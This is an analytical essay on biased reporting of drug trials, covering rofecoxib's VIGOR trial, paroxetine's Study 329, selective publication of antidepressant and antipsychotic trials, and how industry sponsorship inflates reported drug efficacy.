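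VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks, naproxen prevented them, or both. The final count was 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, or about 7.4 and 1.5 per 1,000 patient-years. If the rate among similar patients taking neither drug was 7.4, rofecoxib did not affect the risk and naproxen prevented 80% of heart attacks. If it was 1.5, naproxen had no effect and rofecoxib multiplied the risk by five. Any rate in between would mean that both drugs had some effect. Merck could reasonably have avoided a placebo, since it is hard to leave people with painful arthritis untreated for months, but without one there was no firm basis for attributing the difference to naproxen.

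Later evidence suggested that rofecoxib itself caused harm. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after a trial called APPROVe found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. In a memo for the FDA, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Jenkins and Seligman concluded that rofecoxib, celecoxib and a third COX-2 drug all raised the risk of serious cardiovascular events compared with placebo. A doubling is within VIGOR's 95% interval of 1.68 to 20.13, so the trial's result could have occurred without any protective effect from naproxen. Such an effect may still have contributed to so large a gap.

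CLASS had not shown the same danger. At six months there were 10 heart attacks on celecoxib and 11 on the older drugs. The choice of comparators may partly explain this, because diclofenac acts more strongly on COX-2 than naproxen does, according to Jüni and colleagues. If blocking COX-2 harms the heart, a trial against diclofenac could hide the harm because it would occur in both groups. CLASS also allowed low-dose aspirin, which about a fifth of its patients took. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events*, a report on a later trial of anti-inflammatory drugs, adds that ibuprofen may weaken aspirin's protection of the heart.

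### An earlier closing date for heart attacks

The count of heart attacks rose from 17 to 20 because VIGOR had two closing dates. Researchers stopped counting heart events for the paper on 10 February 2000 but kept counting stomach events until the trial ended. Each group added about 380 patient-years after the earlier date, during which rofecoxib patients had three more heart attacks and naproxen patients had none.

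An earlier closing date for harms than for benefits favours any drug that has both. Counting the three later heart attacks had a modest effect on the main figure, raising the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00, but they mattered more to a secondary claim. Eight of the original 17 heart attacks had occurred in patients whose medical history meant they should have been taking aspirin, and these patients accounted for only 4% of the patient-years. A doctor could conclude from this that rofecoxib was dangerous only for a few people who needed aspirin anyway.

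All three omitted heart attacks were in the remaining patients. Including them changes the count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4, and raises the relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00. Curfman and colleagues call the claimed difference between the two kinds of patient misleading. The claim was already weak, since the confidence interval around the 2.25 went up to 10. Even with all the data, the interval for these patients (0.91 to 12.78) just includes a relative risk of 1, which would mean no difference in risk between the treatments.

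The journal's editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA published updated data, but they had assumed that the heart attacks happened too late to be included in the paper. In November 2005 they saw a memo dated 5 July 2000, disclosed in a lawsuit over the drug. It showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the heart attacks at least two weeks before the authors submitted the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before publication. The editors also found, from a diskette, that someone had deleted other data on cardiovascular events from the manuscript two days before its first submission. They asked the authors for a correction.

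Defenders of the paper said the researchers had followed the rules. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), Merck said that the three heart attacks occurred after a "pre-specified cutoff date" and that it had disclosed them to the FDA in 2000 and in news releases. Schnitzer, one of the paper's authors, told Pharm Exec that the trial's independent safety board had set the date. Eleven authors who did not work for Merck also defended the paper's conclusions in the journal. Curfman replied that they should have sent an update.

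An early closing date chosen by an independent board is a design choice, even if the sponsor benefits. If Schnitzer's account is right, Merck did not pick the date to exclude particular heart attacks. A fixed date also prevents researchers from stopping the count whenever it suits them. But it only determines which events belong in the planned analysis. The authors could still have added a sentence about three later heart attacks, all in patients taking the same drug, and had months to do so. The omission became misreporting once they knew that these events changed a safety result and still let the paper be published without them. The editors can share some blame for the delay, since they had the corrected count for four years before publishing their concern.

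Duration caused a further dispute over APPROVe, the trial that ended rofecoxib's sales. Its 2005 report stated that the extra risk "became apparent" after 18 months, which could suggest that shorter treatment was safe. NEJM Clinician (2006) reports that the journal corrected a misstatement about the paper's statistical test. The journal's consultant found that the data did not show a shorter course to be safe. A trial may need many months to detect a risk that begins much earlier, because events are rare and accumulate slowly.

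### Treatment time in cancer trials

CLASS and VIGOR are two cases that critics noticed, so they can't show how often sponsors gain from the choice of duration. *Duration of treatment in oncology clinical trials* (Haslam, Olivier and colleagues, 2022) looked for a general pattern in a related measure, how long patients stay on a drug. A company testing a new cancer drug wants patients to take it for as long as they benefit. When that drug later becomes the comparator for a rival's product, the rival would gain if patients stopped taking it sooner.

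Haslam and colleagues searched the cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2020 and found 14 that later served as the comparator for a newer drug, in 23 comparisons altogether. In 11 of the 23 (48%), patients took the older drug for less time than in its own original trial. The researchers conclude that there is a bias in favour of the newer treatment.

In 11 of the 23 comparisons, patients took the older drug for less time when it was the comparator, and in the other 12 they took it for longer. That is no more than chance would give. If each comparison were a coin toss, 11 or more would come out shorter about two times in three, and it would take at least 17 to reach the usual threshold for significance.

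The paper relies partly on median treatment times, which fell from 6.0 months in the original trials to 4.9 months in the later ones. But comparing each drug's original and later times in the paper's table gives a median rise of 0.4 months. The average change is a fall of about 0.4 months, because the times for a few drugs fell sharply. Patients took ipilimumab, a melanoma drug, for 6.0 months in its original trial and 1.7 months when it was a comparator. Sunitinib, a kidney cancer drug, went from 6.0 months to 3.1 in one later trial, but to more than 7 in three others.

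An even split might not be the right standard. Haslam and colleagues argue that doctors learn to manage a drug's side effects, so patients should be able to take it for longer in later trials. If so, an even split could still reflect some bias. But treatment time could also fall for reasons other than bias, such as better drugs to switch to. Doctors usually stop a cancer drug when the tumour grows or the side effects become too severe, so treatment time is partly a result of the trial rather than something the sponsor sets. The researchers also had to estimate some durations from how long patients' cancers took to progress.

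Sponsors could influence treatment time, since only one of the 23 later comparisons was blinded, and a doctor who knows that a patient is on the old drug may stop it sooner. The count of 11 out of 23 gives no evidence that this happens. To find out, researchers would need to compare how doctors decide to stop each drug within the same trial.

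## Changed outcomes in Study 329 of paroxetine

In Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in teenagers, the researchers replaced half of the planned outcomes. Company documents later disclosed through a lawsuit show when most of the new outcomes appeared.

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), made paroxetine and paid for the trial. Between 1994 and 1997, doctors at 12 North American centres enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression. For eight weeks, under double-blind conditions, 93 took paroxetine, 95 took imipramine, an older antidepressant, and 87 took a placebo. Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) say in *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* that academic psychiatrists designed the trial and the company changed very little.

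The dose of the comparator, imipramine, was high, as comparator doses were in some of the antipsychotic trials. Patients on imipramine took an average of 206 mg a day. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Restoring Study 329* that the average was 140 mg in six adult trials the company had submitted when seeking approval for paroxetine. About a third of the imipramine group withdrew because of side effects. But the main claim for paroxetine was that it beat placebo, and the imipramine dose could not affect that comparison.

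### Eight planned outcomes and eight published ones

The protocol had two primary outcomes and six secondary ones. Both primary outcomes used the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), on which a higher score means worse depression. They were the average change in score and the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below.

The psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors published the results in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. Their paper also reports eight outcomes, but only four come from the protocol. The P values below compare paroxetine with placebo and come from *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008).

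| Outcome | In the protocol | In the 2001 paper | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in HAM-D score (primary) | Yes | Yes | 0.13 |
| Response (primary) | Yes | Yes | 0.11 |
| Depression scale from the K-SADS-L interview | Yes | Yes | 0.07 |
| Average of doctors' ratings of improvement | Yes | Yes | 0.09 |
| Independence in daily life | Yes | No | 0.15 |
| Self-perception | Yes | No | 0.54 |
| Impact of the illness | Yes | No | 0.46 |
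| Relapse | Yes | No | 0.24 |
| Final HAM-D score of 8 or below | No | Yes | 0.02 |
| HAM-D question on depressed mood | No | Yes | 0.001 |
| K-SADS-L question on depressed mood | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| One of the two best ratings from the doctor | No | Yes | 0.02 |

None of the planned outcomes showed a significant difference, while all four new ones did, one of them only just. The paper's abstract concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

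The researchers had examined many more outcomes than these twelve. Jureidini and colleagues counted at least 19 besides the eight in the protocol, so paroxetine did significantly better on 4 of 27 known outcomes (15%). Le Noury and colleagues found 28 outcomes in the company's internal report. The company had compared both drugs with placebo on each one, using two ways of handling missing data, for a total of 112 tests.

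### The arithmetic of many outcomes

Suppose a drug has no effect, and researchers test it on 20 independent outcomes with the usual threshold of P = 0.05. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of none in 20 tests is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one is therefore 64%, and with 27 outcomes it is 75%. Half of the false positives would favour the placebo, so the chance of at least one in the drug's favour is about 40% with 20 outcomes and 50% with 27.

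Outcomes in a depression trial are correlated, because a patient who feels better tends to improve on several scales at once. Correlation makes a trial less likely to have any false positives, but a trial that has one will probably have several. If all 20 outcomes measured exactly the same thing, there would be a 5% chance that all 20 were false positives and a 95% chance that none were. If they formed five independent groups of four identical outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 23%.

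The four positive results in Study 329 are less impressive than they look, because they are closer to one or two findings than to four. All four came from scales that the protocol already used. Two were parts of the HAM-D, one was a single question from the K-SADS-L interview, and the last applied a cut-off to ratings that the protocol had planned to average. If the 27 outcomes were independent and paroxetine had no effect, four or more would significantly favour it in only about 4 trials in 1,000. Because some of the outcomes are related, four positive results could occur by chance more often than that.

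Researchers can correct for multiple tests by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, though this is too strict when the outcomes are correlated. Le Noury and colleagues criticise the 2001 paper for making no correction at all. With 27 tests the threshold falls to 0.0019, and only the HAM-D question on mood, with a P value of 0.001, would pass. With 112 tests it would fail too. Le Noury and colleagues write that none of the four new outcomes stands up to scrutiny, which seems a little too dismissive of the mood result. Paroxetine may have lifted mood slightly, but one result picked from so many can't establish that.

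### When the new outcomes appeared

Keller and colleagues reply that the academics, not the sponsor, added the extra outcomes, and did so before anyone broke the blind. They say specialists had come to doubt whether the HAM-D suited young patients. A change made then and for that reason would be legitimate, because nobody could yet know which outcomes favoured the drug. However, two of the four added outcomes on which paroxetine beat placebo were also HAM-D measures.

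The documents support this account only in part. The researchers broke the blind in October 1997. A record from April 1997 mentions the HAM-D score of 8 or below and, as a possibility, the doctors' two best ratings. But the first document to list the K-SADS-L question as an outcome dates from November 1998. The company's report refers to an analysis plan written about two months before the unblinding. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for this plan but did not get it. James McCafferty, a senior scientist at the company, said the analysis had shown "a strong statistical trend and we were looking for corroborative evidence".

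The dates matter less than they seem to, because the researchers tested at least 19 extra outcomes and published the four that succeeded, even if they added them all before the unblinding. A reader who sees four successes among eight outcomes will think better of the drug than one who sees four among 27.

The paper also confused one of the new outcomes, a HAM-D score of 8 or below, with response, which was a primary outcome. A patient whose score falls from 20 to 10 has responded, because the score has halved, but does not meet the new outcome. Early drafts called the new outcome "remission". A reviewer for *JAMA*, which rejected the paper, noticed that the definitions of remission and response overlapped. The next version dropped the word "remission" and no longer listed the measure in the methods section, but kept its result where a reader would look for the response rate. The published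 paper stated that paroxetine beat placebo on "response (i.e. primary outcome measure)". This was false, because the difference in response was not statistically significant (P = 0.11).

Keller and colleagues maintain that the abstract and text made it clear that both primary outcomes failed. But the P values they cite come from the results table, which Jureidini and colleagues describe as the only place where the paper reports all eight outcomes accurately. In 2007 a systematic review still credited the trial with success on one of its two primary outcomes. McHenry and Jureidini (2008), in *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting*, also call the Study 329 paper ghostwritten, which Keller and colleagues deny.

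The company's marketing made stronger claims than the paper. In an August 2001 memo, the company told sales representatives that the trial demonstrated "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". The memo mentioned only the positive outcomes.

Other trials have switched outcomes too. Jureidini and colleagues cite a study that compared trial protocols with published papers and found discrepancies in the primary outcomes of 62% of trials. Researchers were more than twice as likely to report an efficacy outcome if it was statistically significant.

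### The 2015 reanalysis

In 2013 a group of researchers called on companies to correct misleading trial reports, and encouraged independent teams to do so if the companies would not. GSK did not offer to correct the paper on Study 329, and replied that it "accurately reflects the honestly-held views" of its authors. Le Noury and colleagues therefore reanalysed the trial from GSK's records, using the outcomes in the protocol.

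HAM-D scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (P = 0.20), and response rates were 67%, 59% and 55% (P = 0.27). These P values come from tests comparing all three groups at once. The protocol allowed researchers to compare a drug with placebo only if the three-way test was significant, but the company's report and the 2001 paper gave only the comparisons of each drug with placebo. The protocol's secondary outcomes showed no significant differences either.

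Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancies between their efficacy analyses and the company's. The two sides agree on the patients' scores but disagree about which outcomes should count.

The reanalysis concludes that paroxetine was "ineffective" in this trial, which is slightly stronger than the data allow. The difference from placebo was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.9. The trial's planners had set 4 points as a difference large enough to matter to patients. The data nearly rule out a benefit of that size, but not a smaller one. Keller and colleagues are right that the results mostly favoured the drug, but that does not justify calling it effective.

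### Suicidal events under "emotional lability"

Doctors described patients' side effects in their own words, and company staff then translated each description into a standard term from a coding dictionary. SmithKline Beecham's in-house dictionary put suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", a phrase that usually means rapid changes of mood. Jureidini and colleagues found six patients with this label in the paroxetine group, five of whom had harmed themselves or reported new suicidal thoughts. The company's report described three more such patients on paroxetine under other labels, bringing the total to at least eight, compared with one on placebo.

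Le Noury and colleagues recoded the events with MedDRA, the dictionary regulators now use, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They compared their patient count with the earlier counts.

| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

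If paroxetine had no effect on such behaviour, a difference from placebo as large as 5 against 1 would arise by chance about one time in five, and one as large as 11 against 2 about one time in 50. The higher count includes events in the weeks when patients were coming off the drug. Le Noury and colleagues accept that other decisions about those weeks and about a few ambiguous cases would give different figures.

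The 2001 paper made side effects harder to see in two other ways. It listed only those that affected at least 5% of patients. If 12 of the 93 patients on paroxetine became agitated, and the coders split them evenly between "agitation", "anxiety" and "nervousness", each label would cover about 4% and none would appear. The paper also grouped psychiatric events under "nervous system" with headaches and dizziness, which are common on placebo. That group had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of 1.8. Without headaches and dizziness, there were 61 and 15, a ratio of about 4.

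Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo. McCafferty, the company scientist, drafted a paragraph that described worsening depression, emotional lability, headache and hostility as related or possibly related to treatment. In the published version, the treating doctors attributed only one patient's headache to paroxetine. The published version also omitted McCafferty's mentions of an overdose and a case of mania.

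Keller and colleagues object to the recoding. MedDRA was not available when they ran the trial, and only one of the two people who reviewed the case records had training in it. They also say the reviewers knew which drug each patient had taken, whereas Le Noury and colleagues say they coded blind. The reviewers read the records of only 93 patients, chosen because they had withdrawn or become suicidal. GSK provided the records through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time, and reading a third of them took about a thousand hours. Two of Le Noury's colleagues, Healy and Jureidini, had also worked for lawyers suing GSK.

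These are fair reasons to doubt the exact figure of 11, but they barely affect the count of at least eight against one, which relies on the company's own descriptions of its patients. Keller and colleagues also cite an FDA analysis in which Study 329 on its own showed no significant increase in suicidal behaviour or thoughts. The confidence interval for its risk ratio ran from 0.42 to 33.21, so the trial was too small to rule out a large increase. In the same analysis, antidepressants of paroxetine's type roughly doubled the risk in young people (risk ratio 1.96, interval 1.28 to 2.98).

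### Between design choice and misreporting

Choosing outcomes is part of trial design. If the planners had chosen a final HAM-D score of 8 or below as the primary outcome in 1993, the same patients' results would have counted as a success (P = 0.02), and nobody could have called the report false. Adding outcomes later is harder to defend, especially without saying how many failed. Presenting the result for remission as the result for response was misreporting because it was untrue.

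The company also had a choice in how to code harms, because the protocol did not name a dictionary, and it used its usual one. Le Noury and colleagues nonetheless treat the trial as misreported, partly because the term "emotional lability" concealed suicidal behaviour. Keller and colleagues call the word "misreported" "pejorative and wrong". The critics have the stronger case on harms, because Keller and colleagues could have written plainly that some of these teenagers had harmed themselves, whichever dictionary the company used.

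In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. Prosecutors also alleged that the company had helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

The journal did not mark the paper until 30 September 2025, when it published an expression of concern. Such notices warn readers while a review is under way, but this one does not describe the concerns. Three weeks earlier, George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil, had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction.

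A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026 because Murgatroyd lacked legal standing, so the ruling did not settle whether the paper is misleading. The following month, the journal had still not retracted the paper, and Murgatroyd was waiting for the results of its review (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). He has since sued again, this time asking that Elsevier attach a corrective notice that customers see before they pay for the article (Demasi, *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*).

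## Selective publication of antidepressant trials

Study 329 appeared in a journal, where critics could examine it, but a company can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Selective publication means choosing which studies or results to publish according to what they show. It is hard to measure because researchers have to know about the unpublished trials.

Researchers can consult the FDA's files on new drugs in the United States, which include failed trials even if the company never published them. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug, and must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It must later report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyse themselves.

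### Seventy-four trials and fifty-one papers

Erick Turner, a former medical reviewer at the FDA, used these files to check the published evidence on antidepressants. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) covers 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 adult patients. The researchers searched for the matching papers and wrote to the companies about any trials they could not find. Few papers named a primary outcome, so the researchers treated the first comparison with placebo in the results as the paper's main finding.

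| FDA's judgement | Trials | Paper agreed with the FDA | Paper presented the trial as positive, against the FDA | No paper found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The questionable trials include some that missed their primary outcome but had significant results on several secondary ones. A doctor who read all 51 papers would have counted 48 positive trials (94%), while the FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive (51%).

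In 11 trials the drug failed on the primary outcome, but the papers presented a positive result as if it were the main one. Nine of these papers left out the failed outcome, and two gave it less prominence. The researchers on Study 329 did much the same, so their trial was not unusual.

A drug that works can still fail a trial. If a drug has an effect size of 0.31, the average in the FDA's data, a trial of 150 patients in two equal groups has slightly less than an even chance of a significant result. About half of such trials will fail by chance, which is close to the failure rate the FDA found. When Turner and colleagues pooled the trials of each drug, all 12 drugs beat placebo, though by less than the published papers reported.

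The average effect size in the FDA's data was 0.37 for the published trials, 0.15 for the unpublished ones, and 0.31 for all of them together. The average in the published papers was 0.41, which is 32% higher than 0.31. The increase for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. Leaving out the unpublished trials raises the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and using the papers' figures instead of the FDA's raises it from 0.37 to 0.41. Omitting unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the exaggeration, and changed analyses account for roughly 40%.

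Turner and colleagues did not know why the 23 trials had no paper. The companies may not have submitted them, or journals may have rejected them. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, said that a third of the trials the journal published in 2003 had negative results, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. This suggests that negative trials could get published, though one year at one journal is weak evidence. The researchers also counted a trial as unpublished if its results had appeared only in an article covering several trials, so the number of trials whose results never appeared in a journal is probably a little lower than 23.

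Commercial motives can't be the whole explanation, because psychotherapy trials are also published selectively. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (De Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Thirteen of them (24%) remained unpublished, and their results were much weaker than those of the published trials.

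De Vries and colleagues extended Turner's antidepressant sample to 105 trials and traced what happened to the negative ones. The FDA had judged 52 of the 105 negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published in journals. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive because outcomes had been omitted or switched. Of the other 15, ten had abstracts that presented the result at least mildly favourably, one had no abstract, and only four stated plainly that the drug had not beaten placebo. Other researchers also cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones. Even a doctor who read the literature carefully could therefore have been unaware that antidepressants had failed trials.

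### Rankings of rival drugs

Selective publication also affects comparisons between drugs, because companies did not all withhold the same share of their trials. Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud reanalysed Turner's 74 trials drug by drug in *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* (2012).

| Drug | Trials in FDA files | Unpublished | Effect size, FDA data | Effect size, published papers |
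|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | 5 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Sertraline | 5 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Mirtazapine | 10 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Paroxetine | 16 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Fluoxetine and sertraline were equally effective in the FDA's data. Sertraline looked much better in the journals because readers could see all five fluoxetine trials but only two of the five sertraline trials. A company that publishes everything is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. An AI developer that publishes all its scores would be at the same disadvantage if its rivals withheld the scores of their weaker model versions.

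Doctors often have to compare drugs that nobody has tested against each other. Researchers can do this indirectly with a network meta-analysis. If drug A beats placebo by 0.4 and drug B beats it by 0.3, they estimate that A is better than B by 0.1. Trinquart and colleagues made all 66 comparisons among the 12 drugs, once with the FDA's data and once with the published papers. In 13 comparisons, the two analyses disagreed about which drug was better. The estimated probability that mirtazapine was the best of the 12 was 7% with the FDA's data and 30% with the papers. It rose to 81% when the researchers used the papers for mirtazapine alone and the FDA's data for every other drug.

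They also found that missing trials alone changed the typical comparison by 61% and altered analyses alone changed it by 56%, so the two mattered about equally for ranking drugs. The percentages look large partly because the differences between antidepressants are small.

A careful reader of the journals would probably not have noticed that trials were missing. Reviewers often look for missing trials with a funnel plot, a graph of each trial's result against its size. If small trials with poor results are missing, the graph is lopsided. Trinquart and colleagues saw no such pattern for any of the 12 drugs, but each drug had ten or fewer published trials, which gives the method little chance of working.

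### Antipsychotics and newer antidepressants

Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley (2012) repeated the analysis for eight newer antipsychotics in *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*. Of the 24 trials they found in the FDA's files, 20 had been published in a journal. The average effect size was 0.47 in the published trials and 0.23 in the unpublished ones. But only four trials were unpublished, so they had little effect on the overall average, which was 0.44 in the FDA's data and 0.48 in the journal articles. That 8% increase could easily be due to chance.

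The most likely reason for the smaller bias is that antipsychotics outperform placebo by more than antidepressants do. The FDA judged two-thirds of the antipsychotic trials positive, so the companies had fewer failures to hide.

These averages cover only comparisons with placebo, but the published papers also left out results in which new drugs did worse than existing ones. In one unpublished trial with more than 400 patients, ziprasidone beat placebo but did worse than haloperidol, an old and cheap antipsychotic, on four of five scales. After the trial ended, its secondary aim changed from comparing haloperidol with ziprasidone to comparing haloperidol with placebo. Another new drug, iloperidone, did significantly worse than an existing antipsychotic in all four of its trials. Its maker published all four, but the papers did not mention these results. Such omissions barely changed the effect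 size against placebo, but they left doctors without the results they most needed to choose between two drugs.

The situation has since improved for antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared as positive. Of the 15 negative ones, seven (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is 4 trials of 37, whereas the 2008 paper has 3 of 36.)

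Six of the other eight negative trials had no paper. The remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a single paper that pooled their results. It handled patients who dropped out with a different method from the one planned, and led with a significant pooled result. With the planned method, the pooled effect size was 0.10 and not significant (P = 0.27).

For the four newer drugs together, the effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the papers. This gap of 0.05 is half the earlier gap of 0.10, but as a percentage of the FDA's figure it fell only from 32% to 21%, because the newer drugs had a weaker effect. In a narrower analysis of doses that the FDA had clearly approved, both figures were 0.33. However, the FDA approves the doses that succeed, so this analysis leaves out many of the results that a company would want to hide.

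The update covers only four drugs, so it's hard to tell whether companies in general have changed. Five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone, and the two newest drugs had no hidden or altered trials. A second drug with vilazodone's record would have made the update look far less encouraging.

### The same drugs with different funders

Turner's studies compare companies' papers with the companies' own files, so they can't show whether someone else testing the same drugs would have got a different result. Oostrom (2024), an economist at Ohio State University, addressed this question in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*. She took double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics from two large meta-analyses, and compared each trial only with others that tested the same two drugs, or the same drug against a placebo. Her main analysis covers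 509 published trials with 1,215 treatment groups.

She counts a drug as sponsored in a trial if its maker or marketer paid for the trial, employed one of the paper's authors, or was named in the paper's acknowledgements or conflicts of interest. When Wyeth pays for a trial of its drug Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, only Effexor counts as sponsored. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Chance could produce such a gap when one group has just three trials, so she combines many pairs of drugs.

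Paroxetine against placebo shows how the calculation works, with response again meaning a fall of at least half in the depression score.

| | Responded on paroxetine | Responded on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine sponsored | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Paroxetine not sponsored | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Subtracting 2 from 16 gives a sponsorship effect of 14 percentage points, which economists call a difference in differences. Comparing 47% directly with 25% would give 22 points, but some of that gap must come from the patients or the setting, because people on placebo also did better in the sponsored trials.

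The paroxetine example illustrates the method but is weaker support for the conclusion. Oostrom's *Online Appendix* lists 29 sponsored groups on the drug and only one unsponsored group, so a chance result in a single trial could account for the 14 points. Across the five drugs with both sponsored and unsponsored placebo trials, the effect averaged 9.5 points, though it was slightly negative for amitriptyline.

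The full analysis fits this equation to all the groups:

y = α + β × Sponsor + γ × X + G + ε

Here y is a drug's advantage over placebo, or over the least effective drug if the trial had no placebo. Sponsor is 1 for a sponsored drug and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of sponsorship. G is a separate constant for each drug in each pair, so trials of paroxetine against placebo, for example, are compared only with one another. X is the rating scale and the decade of publication, and ε is chance variation.

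Oostrom estimates β, the effect of sponsorship, at 0.17 standard deviations. That is 49% of the average advantage across all groups, 0.35, so she writes that a drug appears 49% more effective when its maker is the sponsor. These standard deviations measure how much results vary between treatment groups, not between patients, so the figures aren't comparable with Turner's 0.31 and 0.41. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective drug in their trial.

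The estimate depends on which trials she includes and how she weights them. The intervals below follow from her standard errors.

| Analysis | Sponsorship effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Larger groups count for more | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Without trials before 1991 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| Antidepressants only | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.35 |
| Antipsychotics only | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.21 |
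| Pairs with at least one trial free of sponsors | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
| Pairs tested only in industry-funded trials | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.46 |

The effect seems larger when both sides are companies, which makes sense because each wants the opposite result. Bero and colleagues found a more extreme version in statin trials. The weak result for antipsychotics fits with Turner's finding of little publication bias for those drugs and with the small role of sponsorship in the 2009 meta-analysis by Leucht and colleagues.

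Only 54 of the 509 trials had no sponsored drug, so the study mostly compares companies with each other. It provides much less evidence on how companies differ from independent researchers.

An innocent explanation is that companies test their drugs early and regulators approve those that do well, partly by chance. Later trials, with other funders, then give more ordinary results. Within the same pair, sponsored trials did come about four years earlier. When Oostrom allows for the time since a drug's approval, the effect falls from 0.17 to 0.14, so such luck may explain about a fifth of it.

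### The fall after 2005

From July 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A public register makes it easier to notice when a trial goes unpublished or when researchers change the outcomes they planned to measure.

Oostrom estimates a sponsorship effect of 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant fall. In preregistered trials, the average effect was zero, but these were only 12% of the sample, and the difference from unregistered trials was not significant by the usual standard.

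Registration probably contributed to the decline, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Leaving out the trials from before 1991 removes 13% of the treatment groups and cuts the main estimate from 0.17 to 0.10. The effect must have been especially large in those early trials, so some of the decline came before the journals acted. In 2007 Congress also passed a law requiring companies to report results, and attitudes to hidden trials were changing. Oostrom accepts that she can't separate these influences.

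### How many trials are missing

Oostrom attributes most of the sponsorship effect to selective publication. The two meta-analyses she used also included data on 77 unpublished trials. For sponsored drugs, a result one standard deviation better was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. For unsponsored drugs, the increase was 3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

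To estimate how much this matters, she adds the unpublished trials to the published ones and recalculates the effect. Many more trials presumably remain hidden, so she counts the 77 several times to stand in for them.

| How often each of the 77 counts | Unpublished share of all groups | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 14% | 20% |
| 4 times | 39% | About 50% |
| 19 times | 75% | About 90% |

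Her range of 50% to 90% comes from the last two rows. For the last row, she assumes that three trials are hidden for every one we can see. She bases this on 163 antidepressant trials that researchers registered between 2006 and 2010. Only 23% of them had results in her sample by 2015.

That is a real gap, but three in four seems too high for the sample as a whole. The criteria she lists do not require a registered trial to have been completed, and a trial that stopped before enrolling anyone has no results to publish. Only 31% of Turner's 74 trials were unpublished. At that rate, her 509 published trials would be matched by about 230 unpublished ones, three times the 77 she has, and publication would explain about 40% of the effect. De Vries and colleagues found that all 25 trials in their sample that finished in 2004 or later had been published in a journal, including nine negative ones.

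However, Turner and de Vries studied trials that companies ran to win approval. Most of Oostrom's trials took place after approval, when a company may be testing its drug against a competitor for marketing and need not send the result to the FDA to support an application. A larger share of these later trials could well be unpublished. De Vries and colleagues cite a survey of registered trials of all kinds, in which about half had appeared in a journal within two years of finishing. If half of all trials are unpublished, selective publication would explain a little over half of the effect.

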